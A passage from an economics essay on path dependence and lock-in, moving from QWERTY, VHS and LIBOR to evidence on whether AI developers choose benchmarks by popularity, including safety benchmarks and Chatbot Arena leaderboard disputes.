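The Navy retrained 14 typists on the Dvorak keyboard, and their average speed rose 75%, from 32 to 56 words a minute. Another 18 typists took further training on QWERTY and improved by 28%, from 29 words a minute. But the Navy's report calculated the two groups' gains differently. It compared the first test with the last for the Dvorak group, but the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four for the QWERTY group. This raised the QWERTY group's starting speed and lowered its final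 one. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that the change to the starting speed alone cut the measured QWERTY improvement by almost half.

The report also doesn't explain how the Navy chose either group. Dvorak owned the patent and, according to a later researcher, Earle Strong, ran the experiment himself.

Strong ran a more careful test for the US General Services Administration in the 1950s. Ten government typists needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to reach their old QWERTY speeds on the Dvorak keyboard. They then kept training alongside ten QWERTY typists of matching skill, who improved faster. Strong advised the government to give its typists more QWERTY training rather than retrain them on Dvorak. Two small studies from the 1970s also found that typists needed about 100 hours on Dvorak to get back to roughly their old speed.

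This evidence refutes the ten-day claim, which was always hard to believe because, as Liebowitz and Margolis point out, it implies that employers with large typing pools were turning down an annual return of 2,200%. However, Strong's experiment tested only whether someone who already types on QWERTY should switch. It can't show which keyboard would have been better for a beginner to learn in 1890, and with ten people in each group it could easily have missed a modest difference. Puffert reports that the ergonomic studies cited by Liebowitz and Margolis put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6%, while the ergonomics expert Donald Norman estimates about 10%.

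Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute the popular account of how QWERTY won, which gives much of the credit to an 1888 typing contest in Cincinnati that a touch typist won on a Remington. They found newspaper reports of many other contests around that time, some with record speeds on a rival machine, the Caligraph. They infer that other keyboards had a fair chance and lost on merit.

Puffert is not persuaded, because David's explanation relied far more on typing lessons than on any one contest. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that makers of rival machines could have trained typists, but they don't show that these makers did so while QWERTY was becoming dominant. The most important unanswered question in this history is how much early training came from manufacturers and how much from independent schools that taught only QWERTY.

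Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, question whether accident played any part in QWERTY's success. They argue that the layout came from deliberate, creative design and that earlier studies neglected the competitive and patent strategies behind it.

### Three degrees of path dependence

Even if QWERTY is slightly worse than Dvorak, that doesn't mean anyone made a mistake or should do something about it now. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis separate three claims that people often confuse when they say that history matters.

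First-degree path dependence means only that an early choice persists. Someone who happens to part their hair on the left as a child may do so for life and lose nothing. In second-degree path dependence, people make the best choice they can given what anyone could have known at the time, but it turns out to be worse than an alternative. They may regret the result, and it may be hard to change.

Liebowitz and Margolis count only third-degree path dependence as a market failure. It occurs when people didn't choose a better option even though they knew, or could have found out, that it was better and had a feasible way to get it that was worth the full cost. The opportunity may exist now or may have existed only in the past.

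Their example is the contest between two home video recorder formats, Betamax and VHS. If most buyers had preferred Betamax without knowing that the others did too, a slim early lead for VHS could have grown until VHS took over the market. That would have been a third-degree failure. Under the lock-in argument, benchmarks A and B would follow the same sequence.

Betamax lost to VHS even though Sony had the American market for home recorders almost to itself for nearly two years after launching the format in 1975. When RCA began selling VHS machines in the summer of 1977, they could record for four hours, compared with Betamax's two, and within months they were outselling it. The larger VHS cassette held more tape, which allowed longer recordings at any given picture quality. Betamax's head start thus gave it little protection against a rival whose advantage buyers cared about and could easily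 see.

Popularity still helped VHS win. According to Puffert, Cusumano and others found that manufacturers and distributors increasingly backed VHS because they saw others doing so and expected it to become the standard. The better option for most buyers can win partly by the same process that might have made a worse one win.

### David's answer

David thought the three degrees missed the point because path dependence describes how a process unfolds and doesn't by itself imply that the outcome is good or bad. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, also argues that the third degree barely makes sense. It describes people who all know that they could move to something better and still come out ahead after paying for the negotiations, the guarantees and everything else the move requires. If they are rational, it's hard to see why they wouldn't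 move.

David uses "lock-in" to mean a stable situation that people can't leave without an outside push. Liebowitz and Margolis call staying put efficient if a joint move would cost more than it gains. David replies that those costs might have been avoidable at the start. An economist advising people who are about to choose a standard should warn them of such costs, even if it will be too late to avoid them later.

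His example is the millennium bug. Many older computer programs stored years as two digits and were at risk of malfunctioning in 2000. By the end of the 1990s, repairing them was worth the money, and the repairs counted as productive investment, though part of the expense was a cost that earlier decisions had deferred.

David adds that a government may be able to remedy a failure that private firms can't, for instance by organising a move that a thousand firms can't organise among themselves. The intervention could do more harm than good, but someone has to show that case by case.

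In an earlier reply, *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, David (1999) objects to a popular test of whether QWERTY is inefficient: asking why a company with 3,000 typists hasn't found it profitable to switch. He considers this circular because it assumes that markets correct their own failures. He also asks why those who suspect a loss must prove it is large, when those who think the market did well don't have to prove it is small.

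The first objection seems partly right. A company can fail to profit from a switch because everyone it hires has learned QWERTY, which is weak evidence about what would have happened if they had all learned something else. But the company's decision is still good evidence about whether to switch today. The burden of proof depends on what someone wants to do. A historian can reasonably leave the size of the loss open, but anyone who proposes changing a whole industry's standard needs at least a rough estimate.

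The evidence that convinced David of Dvorak's great superiority was poor, and Puffert, who broadly sides with David, accepts that switching to another keyboard now would cost more than it gains. QWERTY is therefore not a third-degree failure today. It is still unclear whether QWERTY won through an accident of timing, and how much better the outcome would have been if another keyboard had won.

Puffert thinks the small coal wagon that British railways used until the middle of the twentieth century is a stronger case. He cites Scott's estimate that larger, modern wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56% and brought society a return of about 24% a year. But collieries and others owned many of the old wagons, and regulations obliged the railways either to carry them or to pay high compensation. The railways would also have saved little until they had replaced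 a large share of the wagons. The old wagons disappeared only after the government nationalised the coal and railway industries. This would be a third-degree failure only if changing the regulations earlier would have been worth the trouble, which Scott did not examine.

### LIBOR after the scandal

The defects of LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, were much easier to establish than those of the QWERTY keyboard. LIBOR estimated the interest rate at which large banks could borrow from each other without collateral. Lenders wrote it into contracts, so a mortgage might charge LIBOR plus two percentage points, with its rate changing whenever LIBOR did. Derivatives, contracts whose payments depend on some other price or rate, also used it.

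The Grumpy Economist's *Duffie and Stein on Libor* (2015) explains the weakness in LIBOR's design. Every day a panel of banks estimated the rate at which they could borrow, and LIBOR was calculated from these estimates instead of from actual loans. The same banks held contracts whose value depended on the result. For example, a bank due to receive three months' interest at LIBOR on $10 billion would gain $250,000 if the rate rose by one hundredth of a percentage point.

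*Reforming LIBOR and Other Financial Market Benchmarks* (Duffie and Stein, 2015) recounts how news reports in 2008 revealed widespread manipulation of LIBOR. By then LIBOR determined the interest on trillions of dollars of loans. Darrell Duffie, who chaired an international group of market participants on reforming such rates, told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2014) that LIBOR had reached this position almost by historical accident.

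Users had good reasons to keep LIBOR. As Money and Banking's *Eclipsing LIBOR* explains, a financial benchmark gives traders an agreed basis for settling contracts and concentrates their trades on a single instrument, which makes it easier to find a buyer or seller at a fair price. Duffie and Stein describe the depth of the LIBOR markets as self-fulfilling, with traders using them because other traders did. A company with a LIBOR loan that wanted protection against rising rates needed a derivative that also followed LIBOR. A derivative based on a sounder rate might not track the loan's rate, which could leave the company partly exposed. Even a user who disliked LIBOR might therefore pay more, or take on more risk, by being the first to leave.

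LIBOR was also worse only for some purposes. It included a premium for the risk that a bank might fail, which suited banks that wanted their loan income to follow their own borrowing costs. Many derivatives traders didn't need that premium because they only wanted to take a position on the general level of interest rates. Duffie and Stein recommended basing LIBOR on a wider range of real transactions and encouraging these traders to move to other rates, but warned that the move might be hard to arrange without official involvement.

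It took official involvement and many years:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2014 | The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, recommends developing alternative rates with almost no credit risk |
| November 2014 | The US Federal Reserve convenes a committee of market participants to choose a replacement for dollar LIBOR |
| June 2017 | The committee chooses SOFR, a rate based on actual overnight loans secured by US government debt |
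| July 2017 | Andrew Bailey, head of the UK regulator, announces that it will stop pressing banks to contribute to LIBOR after 2021 |
| April 2018 | The Federal Reserve Bank of New York begins to publish SOFR |
| July 2021 | Brokers switch their standard quotes for dollar interest-rate swaps from LIBOR to SOFR |
| December 2021 | The panels for sterling, euro, yen and Swiss franc LIBOR close, and US banks reach their supervisors' deadline for ending most new dollar LIBOR contracts |
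| June 2023 | The panel for dollar LIBOR closes |

The dollar panel closed 15 years after the first reports of manipulation and almost six years after Bailey's announcement. The Federal Reserve's committee estimated that contracts tied to dollar LIBOR totaled about $200 trillion, around 95% of it in derivatives. That total is the amount used to calculate interest, which is far more than the money that changed hands.

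Bailey's announcement changed what traders expected each other to do. Before it, a trader who left LIBOR had to guess whether others would follow. Afterwards, everyone knew that the banks might stop contributing at the end of 2021, and knew that everyone else knew it too. In July 2021, brokers switched their standard quotes to SOFR on the same day, so traders didn't have to decide who would go first.

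Old contracts needed a conversion rule because SOFR has no premium for bank risk and is usually lower than LIBOR. ISDA, the derivatives industry's association, set a fixed amount to add to the replacement rate for each type of LIBOR, based on the typical gap between the two rates over the previous five years. For three-month dollar LIBOR, it was about 0.26 percentage points. Firms that signed ISDA's protocol changed their existing contracts with all other signatories at once, so they didn't have to renegotiate each one. In March 2022, Congress passed a law that supplied a replacement rate for contracts without a workable one.

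LIBOR fits the third degree better than QWERTY does, but only from 2018. In 2008 users knew that LIBOR was unsound, but dollar markets had no replacement ready for general use. SOFR became available in 2018, yet most dollar derivatives used LIBOR for another three years. The eventual switch shows that a joint move was feasible, but the delay was a third-degree failure only if moving sooner would also have been worth the extra cost of hurrying.

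Publishing LIBOR's defects was not enough to make people stop using it, because they needed to use the same rate as the people they traded with.

### What would count as a failure for benchmarks A and B

For the two coding benchmarks, the three degrees separate situations that would look alike on a chart of market share:

| What the evidence shows | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Adopters would choose A even if they couldn't see what others chose | Not lock-in |
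| A leads by luck, and B is no better for the purpose | First degree |
| B is better, but nobody could have known it while A was spreading, and switching now would cost more than it gains | Second degree |
| Adopters knew or could have found out that B was better, and a feasible joint move was worth its full cost, but A kept its majority because it was already ahead | Third degree |

To establish a third-degree failure, a researcher would have to show four things about the same moment in time.

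1. **B was better for a stated purpose.** If the purpose is to predict how well models do ordinary programming work, the researcher needs scores on A and B for the same models, and a separate measure of how those models later performed at work. B's scores should predict that performance better. The Navy study is a warning against leaving this test to B's makers.
2. **Adopters knew this, or could have found out at reasonable cost.** A published comparison from before the choice would be good evidence. So would internal records of a developer that relied on B for engineering decisions while it advertised its scores on A. A comparison published two years later would not do, unless adopters could have run it themselves at the time.
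3. **A feasible move to B would have gained more than it cost.** The costs include new code, computing time, lost comparisons with old scores and the effort of getting everyone to agree. The gains include those of customers and others who rely on the scores.
4. **A's existing lead kept adopters from moving.** If they would have chosen A anyway, the failure lies elsewhere.

The third of these is likely to be the hardest. Suppose 40 organisations use A. Moving to B would cost each of them $30,000, plus $300,000 to organise the move, for a total of $1.5 million. After everyone had moved, better decisions would save the organisations and their customers $1 million a year. If leading models will saturate B within a year, the move loses $500,000 and staying with A is sensible. If B will remain useful for three years, the move gains $1.5 million, and failing to move could be third-degree. The researcher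 has to judge the choice by the forecast of AI progress that was reasonable at the time, not by what happened afterwards.

The annual saving would also be hard to estimate. One could find customers who chose a model by its rank on A, work out which model they would have chosen by rank on B, and have both models do a sample of the customers' work. The difference in the cost of correcting the results would give a rough value for better measurement.

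The best opportunity to switch may already have passed. When A led by only 51 to 49, a joint move to B would have required only about half of the adopters to change. If A later reached 90%, far more would have to move, and they would lose more old scores. A third-degree failure could therefore have occurred at 51% even if switching is no longer worthwhile. Liebowitz and Margolis's definition allows for this, and also covers part of David's complaint about losses that were avoidable at the start.

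The researcher also needs to say who could have organised the move. Forty competing developers might be unable to agree on a date, but a large customer or a research funder could set one by announcing that it will ask for scores on B from next January. The same history may be second-degree if the researcher counts only what developers could do by themselves, but it is a third-degree failure if a funder could have organised the move for less than the gain.

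A confidential survey could supply evidence on the last condition by asking adopters which benchmark they would use if most others stayed with A, and which if most moved to B. Adopters who would choose A in both cases prefer it for reasons of their own, while those who would follow the majority in both cases are staying with A because others use it. If most of these followers also think B is the better test, they may be like Liebowitz and Margolis's imaginary video buyers, who didn't know that the others agreed with them. Publishing the results would then be an easy remedy to try. If adopters moved to B soon afterwards, that would be strong evidence that the move had been feasible all along.

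## Whether AI developers choose benchmarks by popularity

A confidential survey of that kind would be a direct way to find out whether adopters follow each other. Most of the existing evidence is counts of who uses which benchmark, where imitation is hard to tell from independent choice.

### Concentration in research papers

The best-known counts of benchmark use are dated, as they cover academic research from before 2023. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, analysed 3,765 benchmarks in language processing and computer vision. Their data came from Papers With Code, a website that collected benchmark results from research papers. The top 10% of language datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 90% combined. In vision, the top 5% appeared in as many papers as the other 95%. About half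 of the benchmarks had results from fewer than three points in time.

Age probably explains part of this inequality, since older datasets have had longer to collect users. When Ott and colleagues looked only at datasets with first results from 2018, the top 22% in language and the top 21% in vision matched the rest combined.

In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) studied how researchers reuse datasets. They covered 43,140 papers from 2015 to 2020, according to a summary with the same title (Koch 2023). Communities working on a particular task concentrated on fewer and fewer datasets, and often borrowed datasets from other tasks. Language processing was an exception, with more new, task-specific benchmarks than average.

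Researchers might borrow a dataset designed for a different task because it is popular rather than suitable, but they might also do so to save the cost of building one, regardless of how many others have borrowed it.

Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, put more weight on imitation. They compare a benchmark's early success to that of a social media post that goes viral, and they describe reviewers who criticise papers for leaving out a familiar dataset. Their main example is GLUE, a collection of eight language tasks. They checked the papers on improving pretrained language models that had more than 500 citations, and every one used GLUE. This sample excludes papers that used other benchmarks and were cited less, so we can't tell from it how many researchers felt free to choose differently.

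Researchers may also reuse a dataset because they don't know the alternatives. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) describes reusing datasets from earlier papers as the default and notes that many good datasets remain undiscovered. A better catalogue might therefore change which datasets researchers choose, even if they were just as willing to follow a majority.

### Eleven developers in 2025

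Companies now announce new models mainly in blog posts and press releases, where no reviewer can insist on a particular benchmark. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) found that 11 leading developers highlighted 231 different benchmarks when they released 139 models in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release.

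A few benchmarks were much more common than others. AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American high-school mathematics competition, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. The tenth most common benchmark appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%. According to figures from Baack and colleagues, 17 benchmarks each had the support of at least six of the 11 developers.

This fragmentation does not necessarily contradict the concentration in research papers, because the two partly measure different things. Suppose ten developers each report scores on the same five benchmarks and on five others that nobody else uses. Together they use 55 benchmarks, and 50 of these, or 91%, have only one user. Yet half of the reported scores are on the five shared benchmarks. The field therefore looks fragmented when we count benchmarks but concentrated when we count scores. Research papers had a similar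 mixture of a few very popular datasets and many that hardly anyone used.

Researchers writing a paper usually have to compare a new method with earlier ones, which requires using the same test. A company announcing a product can instead choose whichever benchmarks make it look good, and can add an unusual benchmark without dropping a familiar one. The benchmarks in the announcements were also newer: 28.1% dated from 2025 itself, so many had had only a few months to spread.

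Some developers also promote tests they made themselves. Baack and colleagues counted 36 benchmarks that a developer had created or helped create and then used on its own models. Even if no other developer used any of these, they would make up only a quarter of the 146 benchmarks with a single user, so most of the fragmentation must have other causes.

The preferences of Western and Chinese developers differed considerably:

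| Benchmark | What it contains | Overall rank | Rank among Western developers | Rank among Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in 14 subject areas | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| MMMU | College-level questions with images | 6 | 2 | 30 |
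| MMMLU | Translated exam questions | 11 | 8 | 45 |

To produce these ranks, Baack and colleagues multiplied the number of developers that highlighted a benchmark by the number of releases in which it appeared, then took the square root. A benchmark with nine developers and 16 releases would score 12, while one with a single developer and 16 releases would score 4. A company therefore can't easily get its preferred benchmarks ranked highest just by releasing many models.

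The two groups of developers slightly resemble two worlds in the Music Lab experiment, where different songs became hits. But the Music Lab worlds had the same kinds of visitors and no contact with each other, while Western and Chinese developers can read each other's announcements and may need different tests. A developer whose models can't process images has no use for MMMU, however popular it is. The different rankings could therefore result from different needs, imitation within each group, or both.

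Baack and colleagues also suggest that criticism does little to reduce a benchmark's popularity. Their example is Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse published a review of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions, and estimated that 29% had answers that directly conflicted with peer-reviewed research. More than 60% of the year's mentions of the benchmark in release announcements came after that review.

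This is weaker evidence than it seems that developers don't care about validity. Chemistry, biology and medicine make up about 18% of the questions, so errors at that rate would affect about 5% of the whole benchmark. A developer could reasonably decide that the other questions were still useful, especially for ranking models that were far apart. The case does show that developers can keep using a benchmark after a fault in it is published, whereas Bikhchandani and colleagues' theory of fragile cascades might suggest that they would stop.

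The announcements show only which benchmarks companies chose to advertise. A company could follow its competitors in public while independently choosing other tests for internal use.

### Safety benchmarks and their authors

None of the 231 benchmarks addressed safety or bias, which companies usually cover in separate technical documents. There are signs of a default choice in these areas. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 56 benchmarks and lists which of them appear in 11 recent commercial releases. Three of these releases, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, used the accuracy score from BBQ, a test of social bias. Two of the three used no other bias benchmark, and the third used one other. Three releases can't show whether the companies copied each other, saw no good alternative, or wanted to compare each new model with their earlier ones.

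Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, looked for features that go with wider adoption. They studied 31 safety benchmarks for language models, all from the two years after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The benchmarks covered three problems:

- prompt injection, in which text that a model reads contains instructions from an attacker
- jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards
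- hallucination, in which a model presents false statements as fact.

Nobody keeps a central record of which researchers run which benchmark, so Chu and colleagues approximated adoption by citation density, the average number of citations per day since a benchmark became public, excluding citations by its own authors. They compared each benchmark's citation density with the highest h-index among its authors. A researcher has an h-index of 40 if 40 of their papers each have at least 40 citations. The rank correlation was 0.71, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

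Famous authors might draw attention to a weak benchmark, but they might also make better benchmarks. Chu and colleagues say they can't separate these explanations. Even if fame does cause adoption, the correlation between them is little evidence of herding, which occurs only if later adopters choose a benchmark because earlier ones did. An author's reputation exists before anyone adopts the benchmark, so it adds to the benchmark's appeal in the same way as a fixed default setting.

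Two doctoral researchers tried to run each available benchmark, allowing up to four hours for setup and repairs. Only 39% of the 31 benchmarks ran without modification. Benchmarks with runnable code had a significantly higher citation density than those without accessible code, but Chu and colleagues couldn't establish a difference between benchmarks whose code ran and those whose code was available but didn't run.

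The researchers found no significant link between adoption and coding standards, such as how tidy and maintainable a program is. But only 27 of the benchmarks had public code, so a correlation would have to reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant, and more after they corrected for testing many correlations. They could easily have missed a modest preference for well-written code.

Good code also doesn't make a benchmark valid, since a jailbreak benchmark can run perfectly and still contain only attacks that no real attacker would try. Chu and colleagues did not measure validity, so their results show at most that researchers don't seem to reward code quality, not that researchers prefer worse safety benchmarks.

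The faulty code weakens one good reason to choose the benchmark most others use, which is that the scores can be compared. When the two testers ran into outdated code for connecting to OpenAI's models, one rewrote it according to the official guide and the other added a workaround. If laboratories also make their own fixes, their scores on the same benchmark may come from slightly different tests and be less comparable than users expect.

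Convenience might explain much of what looks like herding. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews research on a technique for training classifiers when examples of one category are rare. In this field, practices spread when a tool made them easy and reviewers came to expect them. KEEL, a free software package, supplied dozens of ready-to-use datasets. These datasets first appeared in the reviewed studies in 2013, and 67% of the studies since 2021 have used them.

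A widely cited recommendation with less practical support did not spread. A 2015 paper with more than 5,000 citations recommends the PR-AUC score for this kind of data, but fewer than one study in ten uses it. Citations can therefore be a poor measure of use, which is a reason for caution about the results for safety benchmarks. Popularity may still have contributed to KEEL's use, since reviewers may have come to expect its datasets partly because so many papers already used them.

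### What practitioners say

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people in the United States who worked in research, product development or policy and had used benchmarks or decided against them. A doctoral student said that people use several popular language model tests "because everyone uses them". Another researcher valued benchmarks because "the whole community knows you measure the same thing". The first answer suggests convention, while the second is closer to increasing returns, since a shared test makes results comparable.

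Hardy and colleagues labelled passages in the transcripts by topic, including the reasons people gave for choosing a benchmark:

| Reason for choosing a benchmark | Passages |
|---|---|
| Relevant to a specific use | 9 |
| Widely used | 6 |
| Used before | 3 |
| Trust in its developer | 3 |
| Well designed | 1 |

The numbers are counts of passages, not people, and come from a small group recruited partly through personal recommendations, so they can't establish how common each reason is in the field. They do suggest that popularity is a consideration, though not the only one. The low count for good design may understate concern for validity, because wanting a benchmark to fit a specific use is partly a concern for validity.

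The pressure to conform seemed strongest in research. One interviewee said an academic paper won't get published if its method doesn't beat the benchmark. People in product and policy work used public scores for rough comparisons but rarely for important decisions, and many built their own tests. One of these people had read through the questions in MMLU, a well-known exam-style benchmark, and called them "awful". *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* still lists MMLU in seven of the 11 releases it covers from 2025 and early 2026.

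If developers who report MMLU scores share this low opinion of the benchmark, they aren't using its popularity as evidence of quality. Further criticism would then do little to change their behaviour, but it might change if readers stopped paying attention to the scores. The interviews do not show how many developers hold this opinion.

### Separating popularity from appeal

To find out how much popularity itself matters, a researcher has to change how popular a benchmark appears without changing the benchmark. Nobody seems to have done this with AI benchmarks, but two studies from 2026 came close.

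Shen and Sood (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, ran field experiments on software packages for the programming language Python. On GitHub, where many developers share code, users star projects to show interest or approval. Shen and Sood bought stars for a random selection of new packages. The purchases had no detectable effect on downloads or on other signs of interest, such as the number of people who copied the code to work on it. In a second experiment, they manipulated the packages' download numbers and again found no detectable effect.

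This is the best evidence against premise 1 from a setting close to AI development, because people were choosing real tools for their own work. But a new package with some extra stars is still far from leading its field, and potential users who never visited its page would not have seen the stars. The experiments didn't test whether programmers would favour the slightly more popular of two established packages. Also, a benchmark often needs to be the same one everyone else uses to be useful, which isn't usually true of a software package.

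The second study found a very large effect, but its participants were AI agents. Chupilkin (2026), in *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, asked agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to choose which of 114 economics papers to read in full. Each agent saw every paper's title and abstract, and how many earlier agents had chosen it.

Chupilkin picked 20 papers of middling appeal and started a random half of them with five fake selections. In a paired group of agents, the other half started with the fake selections. He used ten pairs of groups, so he could compare each paper's results with and without them. Agents chose a paper 60.00% of the time when it started with fake selections and 14.45% of the time when it didn't, a difference of 45.55 percentage points.

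Part of that difference may come from papers that lost attention because others had a false head start. The difference also can't be used to estimate the effect on people, since Hashemi and colleagues found that language models followed popularity far more than human participants did. But the design would work well for benchmarks if a researcher replaced the abstracts with benchmark descriptions and the agents with people who evaluate AI models.

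The catalogue experiment with "most used" labels would be more realistic, and it could also test the effect of full usage counts by showing them to a random half of visitors. The experiment wouldn't require made-up numbers. If benchmark A led in total users and benchmark B led in new users this year, the catalogue could show total users to some visitors and new users to the rest.

The researcher should record which benchmarks visitors later run and report, as well as which ones they click on. In the music experiments, popularity mainly affected which songs people tried. If the same is true of benchmarks, visitors might open A's page more often because of its count, examine it, and then use B.

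Further random assignments could reveal why people follow the count:

| What the catalogue adds for some visitors | Reason it would test | Result that would support that reason |
|---|---|---|
| An independent report on how valid A and B are | Popularity as evidence of quality | The count matters less to visitors who get the report |
| Scores of the main current models on both benchmarks | Comparability | The count matters less to visitors who get the scores |
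| A request to choose a benchmark for private use only | Approval | The count matters less than it does for public use |

The last comparison would be harder to interpret than the others, because people who choose a benchmark for private use may also care less about comparing their scores with other people's.

The catalogue would need about 400 visitors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point effect of the counts on the choice between A and B, and about 1,600 to detect a five-point effect. Few people choose which scores a leading company advertises, so a survey could instead ask each of them to make a series of choices for imaginary product launches, with randomly assigned information about which benchmarks their competitors had used. Fifty participants making 20 choices each would provide 1,000 decisions, although decisions by the same person would count for less than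 independent ones. Their survey choices might also differ from what their companies would publish.

Existing benchmark catalogues may already hold useful evidence. Suppose a website lists the ten most-used benchmarks on its first page and the eleventh on its second. The tenth and eleventh may have almost the same number of users, but visitors are much more likely to see the tenth. If benchmarks that narrowly reached the first page repeatedly gained more new users than those that narrowly missed it, their position would be the likely cause. This comparison would need records from many weeks and many kinds of benchmark, because a single pair could differ for other reasons. It would measure the effect of a benchmark being easy to see, which may differ from the effect of knowing that it is popular.

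## How benchmark adoption differs from music downloads

Whether a weaker benchmark can keep its lead depends on more than how strongly people follow usage counts. Benchmarks change as people use them, while the songs in Music Lab stayed the same throughout the experiment. Developers choose benchmarks again with every release, but Music Lab visitors could not take back a download. A benchmark also loses its purpose once it becomes too easy, whereas no song left the menu because listeners had finished with it. Some of these differences make lock-in less likely than the experiments suggest, but others can keep a bad benchmark in use or make a good one bad after it has taken the lead.

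### Places in the headline table

A developer that adopts one benchmark doesn't have to give up another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports results on at least nine tests of programming and command-line work alone.

Cost seldom forces a choice between benchmarks. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) gives an average cost of $6.72 per task for the next model on FrontierCode 2.0, a newer coding test, at a high-effort setting. At that price, one run of a 150-task test costs about $1,000, and even at the most expensive setting it costs less than $7,000.

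So premise 3 of the lock-in argument, that adopters must in effect pick one option, is false when developers run benchmarks. It is closer to true when they advertise the results, because many readers never get beyond the main table. But A and B can both have a row in that table. Anthropic's launch comparison for Fable 5.2 has 15 score lines. With that much room, what matters most is whether a benchmark gets in at all, and a 51 to 49 lead over B does not protect A unless developers think one coding test is enough.

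A benchmark's prominence can also change quickly. The summary table in the September card covers 13 benchmarks, but not FrontierCode or FrontierSWE v2, another new coding test. Two months later, Franzen used those two to illustrate Fable 5.2's lead in coding.

Using several benchmarks at once weakens lock-in, but it helps little where people rely on a single number, as in a slogan or a legal threshold.

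### A fresh choice at every release

Baack and colleagues studied announcements from 11 leading developers. Those developers made 139 releases in 2025, so each had about a dozen chances that year, on average, to change its tests.

In the earlier example with 20 followers in every 100 adopters, each adopter picks A with probability 0.55 while A leads and 0.35 while B leads. Suppose there are only 11 adopters, all of them choose again in every round, and the leader is whichever option got more adopters in the previous round. Even when A leads, B wins the next round about 37% of the time.

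| | 11 adopters | 1,001 adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that B wins the next round while A leads | 37% | Under 0.1% |
| Average length of a lead for A | Under 3 rounds | Over 1,000 rounds |
| Chance that A wins the next round while B leads | 15% | Practically zero |

Under the same influence curve, A's accidental lead is effectively locked in when there are 1,001 adopters but not when there are 11. In the smaller group, the lead keeps switching, and over many rounds A is ahead only about 29% of the time.

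These figures assume that the adopters in a round choose independently, given which option led the previous round. If all 11 copied one company that chose A with probability 0.55, B would win 45% of the rounds, so copying within a round makes reversals more likely. Habit makes them less likely. If A leads by eight developers to three and only two of the eight reconsider, B can't take the majority even if both switch. Companies that want an unbroken series of scores have a good reason not to switch.

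It also matters which count people look at. Someone who reads the latest announcements sees only recent choices, while a catalogue sorted by total citations still counts papers from five years ago. Among leading developers, though, an accidental lead is probably much less secure than a song's, because there are few developers and they choose repeatedly. The larger population of academic researchers is closer to the right-hand column.

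### Scores worth advertising

Visitors to Music Lab had nothing to gain from any particular song's success, but a company launching a model wants a comparison table that shows its model winning. By Franzen's count, one of the two new Claude models led on 13 of the 15 rows in Anthropic's table. Anthropic had chosen the tests, and several rows had no score for one of the main rivals, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

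Companies' desire to report good scores weakens lock-in, because a company that does badly on benchmark A has a reason to promote benchmark B. When a new model changes the ranking on A, the companies that lose their places may look for another test. But a test that makes their models look good need not be valid, so most companies could adopt a weaker benchmark this way without any lock-in.

Popularity can limit how freely developers choose which scores to report. When every rival reports a score on A, readers may assume that a developer that leaves it out has a model that did badly, so the developer may publish even a mediocre result. This pressure is much weaker when only half the field uses A, because readers can infer less from a missing score. It therefore mainly protects benchmarks that nearly everyone already uses.

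Shared benchmarks are valuable because they allow comparisons, but those comparisons can be less exact than a table suggests. On FrontierCode, Fable ran at a higher effort setting than Carbon. Developers also used different tasks for one cybersecurity test. Because of such differences, a developer loses less comparability by switching to another test.

### Chatbot Arena and the luckiest variant

A company can also keep using the popular benchmark and choose which version of its model to enter. The best-known dispute about this concerns Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that began at the University of California, Berkeley. Willison (2025) explains in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that visitors send a prompt to two anonymous models and pick the answer they prefer. The site turns these votes into ratings like those of chess players. Willison wrote that billions of dollars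 of investment had come to depend on the scores.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) objected in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a handful of companies could privately test several variants of a model and retract the scores they didn't like. In the most extreme case they reported, one company tested 27 variants. Even if all 27 were equally good, the best score would overstate the model's ability, because it would belong to the variant with the luckiest votes.

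LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any company could test as many variants as the site had capacity for, under a policy public since March 2024. It estimated the effect of luck at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this effect vanishes as new votes arrive. It also said the critics' figure of over 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores.

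A rough calculation supports the operators on the size of the effect. With 3,000 votes against equal opponents, a rating has a standard error of about six points, so the highest-rated of 50 equally good variants would score about 14 points too high. A model with an 11-point advantage wins about 51.6% of its comparisons, while one with a 100-point advantage wins 64%. Still, a small error can decide which of two close models ranks first, and when the same rules apply to every company, those with the most variants gain the most.

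New votes also won't remove the advantage of a variant that visitors really do prefer. LMArena argues that any sizeable gain must come from a substantially better model. That is true if the purpose is to predict which answers Arena's visitors will like, but a law firm that needs accurate citations might be worse off with the most popular of 27 variants than with one that visitors liked less.

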